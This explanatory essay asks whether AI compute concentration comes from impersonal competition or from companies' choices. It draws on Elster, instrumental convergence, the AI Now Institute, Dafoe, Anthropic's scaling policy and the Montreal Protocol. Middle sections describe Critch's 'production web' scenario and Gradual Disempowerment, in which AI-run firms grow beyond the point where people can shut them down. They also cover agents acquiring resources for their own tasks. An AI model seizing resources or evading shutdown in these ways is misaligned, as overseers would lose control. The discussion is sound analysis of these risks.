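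In a famous example, the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board to represent two groups of residents, and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins tend to end up in separate blocks even if each resident is content with only a third of the neighbours being similar. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the resident leaves and the one he joins, which can prompt others to move.

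Schelling's model proves that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it. It doesn't prove that American cities became segregated this way, and landlords, banks and governments deliberately kept black families out of many districts. Arthur's model of competing technologies likewise shows that one technology can take over a market without anyone planning it, but historians still have to find out whether anyone planned it in a given case.

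The benefits of a pattern are another tempting explanation. Large training runs benefit chip makers, for instance, so one might conclude that the AI industry trains large models because chip makers gain from it. The social theorist Jon Elster objected to this kind of reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. On his account, a benefit to some group explains a practice only if five things are true:

- the practice produces the benefit;
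- the benefit really is good for the group;
- the people who carry on the practice do not intend the benefit;
- the group does not recognise that the practice causes it;
- the benefit keeps the practice going, through a causal loop that passes through the group.

People who argue from benefits often show the first two and assume the last. Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, may be an example of the loop. Suppose that $100 spent on chips brings a chip maker $50 of profit, and it invests a tenth of that in customers who spend it all on more chips. The extra $5 of spending leads to another 25 cents, and so on, for a total of about $105. The loop then accounts for only about a twentieth of the spending. It would account for half if the chip maker invested all its profit in those customers.

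Nvidia also fails the fourth condition, because it surely knows that it benefits from its customers' spending. When a group sees a benefit and acts to secure it, the simpler explanation is that the group wanted the benefit. This explanation also fits most lobbying over AI.

### Selection and the pursuit of resources

The claim is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed for AI. More money, energy and computing power help an agent pursue almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same resources.

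Selection needs only a population of variants that spread at different rates, and none of them has to have a goal. Trees in crowded forests, for example, grew taller over many generations because taller trees got more light. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, requires an agent that can plan, but it doesn't require rivals. A machine tasked with calculating as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for more computers even if it had no competitors.

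The claim that AI will accumulate resources can mean that customers and developers will keep choosing systems that need a lot of computation, or that an AI agent will acquire computing power for its own task. The rise in training compute since 2020 is evidence only of the first, because people decided to pay for it. The two could eventually combine if agents that gathered resources did better at their work and developers therefore copied them more often.

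Instrumental convergence applies to the people who run AI companies. One founder may want to cure diseases, another to sell advertising and a third to beat China, but all of them need chips. Replacing one founder with another who has a different ambition would probably not reduce the number of chips the company orders. This is a second reason heavy use of computation could return after the people in charge change, even before competition has eliminated anyone.

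### The case that companies concentrate AI on purpose

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the largest companies were shaping the AI market to consolidate their power. On this view, concentration comes from contracts and campaigns that executives could have decided against.

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI is the main example. Microsoft supplied computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, OpenAI committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave up a share of its future revenue. The arrangement later became less exclusive, but in 2025 Microsoft was still entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was paying it more than $1 billion a year for services. Google and Amazon made deals with Anthropic, and Microsoft made another with the French developer Mistral.

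Large companies can also bring AI to people who never asked for it. Google put its Gemini model into its search engine, and Microsoft promotes its Copilot assistant to businesses that already use its office software. In January 2025 an efficient model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed investors, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute's explanation is that cheaper models help whoever owns the products and the data centres, so the same firms gain whether AI needs more computation or less.

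The institute adds that these companies negotiate special electricity contracts, often confidential, whose costs can fall on other customers. It blames data centres for six rate rises in Georgia in less than two years, which raised household bills by 37 per cent, though Georgia was also paying for two very expensive new nuclear reactors. The companies also pit state governments against each other to get tax breaks.

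Payments and acquisitions strengthen the case that some companies intend concentration. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2008 that "it is better to buy than compete", and Facebook later bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

A company can create increasing returns, though economists often treat them as a property of the technology. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, which makes their products harder to leave. If a network effect exists only because a company refused to let rivals connect, the feedback resulted from that company's decision, even though it looks like an impersonal force.

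The evidence that companies pursue concentration is therefore overwhelming. It is harder to tell how much concentration would remain if they stopped. Web search is one of the few markets where researchers have estimated something close to this. Payments to make a search engine the default work mainly because users are inattentive or unfamiliar with the alternatives. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, removing both factors, along with any obstacles to switching, would add only 13 percentage points to Bing's share, so the payments probably account for no more than that today, and Google would keep most of its lead without them. The estimate does not cover what earlier deals contributed to Google's reputation.

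A deliberate attempt to dominate a market can also fail. Zuckerberg bought two of Facebook's rivals, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the US government had not shown that Facebook's owner, Meta, still held a monopoly, largely because TikTok had become a strong competitor.

The cloud deals closely resemble one another, which suggests that the companies' positions explain more than their leaders' personalities. A developer short of computing power and a cloud company with money to invest have obvious reasons to sign such a contract. The Chinese industry is a rough version of the replacement test, since it has different managers and a different government. Alibaba also owns a large cloud business, develops its own models and invests in smaller developers. But Chinese companies imitate American ones, so the test is not independent.

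This favours the third case, in which some people want the pattern but others would have produced something similar. It does not excuse the contracts or mean they can't be prevented. Replacing Microsoft's managers might change little, but a ban on exclusive deals would bind any manager. The institute's evidence is strongest on this point, because many of the practices it describes depend on rules that a legislature or regulator could change.

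### Whether a country can opt out

Even if the pattern would return with other people in charge, a country or company might still hope to stay out of it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of when that is possible, military–economic adaptationism. It holds that people choose their technologies, but military and economic competition limits which choices last. For example, a state that rejects a powerful weapon may lose a war to a neighbour that adopts it, or may adopt the weapon itself to avoid losing.

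The theory applies only if competition is strong and the technology affects who wins. The scale of analysis matters most. Dafoe argues that two historians can both be right when one studies a single factory over five years and sees people argue about designs and compromise, while the other compares continents over three centuries and sees nearly all of them adopt steam power and then electricity.

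Japan illustrates the first condition. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended a long period of civil war in the early seventeenth century, they restricted the making of guns and largely closed the country to Europeans. Japanese weapons changed little for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed quickly. (It had never given up guns completely, since farmers kept many to protect their crops.)

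Statistical evidence also supports Dafoe's mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad use more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted 20 important technologies between 1820 and 2009, and argue that competition among states speeds adoption. But countries can adopt technologies faster without choosing the ones that need the most resources, and a fast adopter can have many competing suppliers.

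The rivalry between the United States and China meets the first condition for AI. Whether AI meets the second depends on the use. A better system for finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers could matter in a war, while a better system for writing advertisements probably would not. A country could therefore find it hard to do without the military system and quite easy to restrict the advertising one.

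### Stories in which companies cannot stop

Critch applies similar reasoning to companies. In his story of the "production web", software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated ones trade among themselves, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, but by then people depend on them too much to shut them down.

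He tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate in time to keep up. They all end the same way because competition to produce more drives each one. The stories clearly illustrate what an agent-agnostic process would look like, but they aren't evidence that one exists, since the author decides how each story ends.

Readers objected in the comments that the companies' owners seem to drop out of the story halfway through. They argued that if each AI system does what its shareholders want, an automated company will still pay them and will warn them if the oxygen is running out. Faster production alone, on this view, doesn't change who benefits from the proceeds. Critch replied that the boards give up control gradually. Meetings with the automated chief executive slow the company down, so each board holds fewer of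 them, while wishing the other boards would stop cutting theirs.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much human oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that pursues only growth expands by 10 per cent a year. A rival that diverts 1 per cent of its investment to what its shareholders care about grows by 9.9 per cent. After 50 years it is still 96 per cent as large, so it can easily survive. If human oversight instead cuts the rival's growth to 5 per cent, after 50 years it is only a tenth as large. The objection is therefore convincing only if oversight slows growth very little. Nobody has measured this effect for companies run mostly by AI systems.

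*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

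In their account, opting out would be hard because those who keep people in charge fall behind those who don't. Voters could protect human workers by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are too close to technological determinism. He argues that every feedback in them makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke political conflict well before the technology arrives, and calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". The fights over data centres and state AI laws suggest he is right to expect opposition.

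Jedlička is less convincing about what opposition would achieve. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate against it, and they give reasons why this might fail. Jedlička's historical examples show that the trend could change direction or reverse, but not how likely that is. Both sides would learn more from a case in which somebody tried to stop competing.

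### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

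If the claim is right, a company under competitive pressure would say almost exactly that. But a company's stated reason is weak evidence of what forced it to act, particularly when the reason excuses it from a burdensome promise. The argument also rests on the assumption that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Competition was not the only reason, either. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest security measures might be impossible for a single company.

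Whether two developers need an enforced rule to slow down depends on what each gains by racing alone. Suppose each gets 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a developer that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone earns 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only an enforced rule will stop them. If racing alone earns 2.5, each does better by slowing down as long as the other does too, so they need only a way to check on each other.

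Anthropic says it is in the second situation. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments that apply when the company is confident that the other relevant developers are taking equivalent measures. That condition has not yet been met, so we don't know whether the company would honour the commitments.

Competition can also spread caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares a "race to the top" to the invisible hand. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. This pressure works only where employees or customers can see the practice and care about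 it.

By November 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, but he still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

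So a leading developer can pause, at least for a while. Anthropic's pause is only a mild test of whether a developer can do this without losing customers, because Anthropic still sells its existing models, which were about level with OpenAI's best when the pause began. If Anthropic kept its customers for a year while rivals released better models, that would be much stronger evidence that the race is optional.

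Slowing down may not spread control more widely, either. In the sceptical blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei's first call to slow down, in September. He suspects that the idea works as a "moat" around the leading companies. A limit on the pace could have that effect if it stopped newcomers from catching up, though a limit on only the most capable models would give newcomers a better chance.

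### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have escaped this kind of trap before. In the 1970s manufacturers around the world used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The chemicals were cheap, stable and safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. A company that gave up CFCs on its own would have borne the cost while everybody shared the benefit.

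The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments tightened this to an almost complete ban by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. In terms of the two-developer case, this lowered the reward for racing alone, because a country that kept making CFCs would have fewer places to sell them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

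The treaty let people keep their refrigerators by moving the industry to other chemicals, which was possible because manufacturers could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce them too.

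An agreement about AI would be harder to reach than the one that banned CFCs. Nobody has a substitute with all the abilities of the most powerful models but not the risks, and a government may value a lead in AI far more than it valued cheap refrigerants. Checking what happens inside a data centre is also harder than detecting a gas in the air. Scientists noticed in 2018 that somebody was releasing a banned CFC, and traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

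Concentrated ownership made the Montreal agreement easier, since fewer than two dozen companies produced most of the world's CFCs. Governments could likewise find it practical to apply a limit through the few firms that make advanced AI chips. But the treaty did little to spread ownership, because the big chemical companies had the laboratories to develop the substitutes and went on to sell them.
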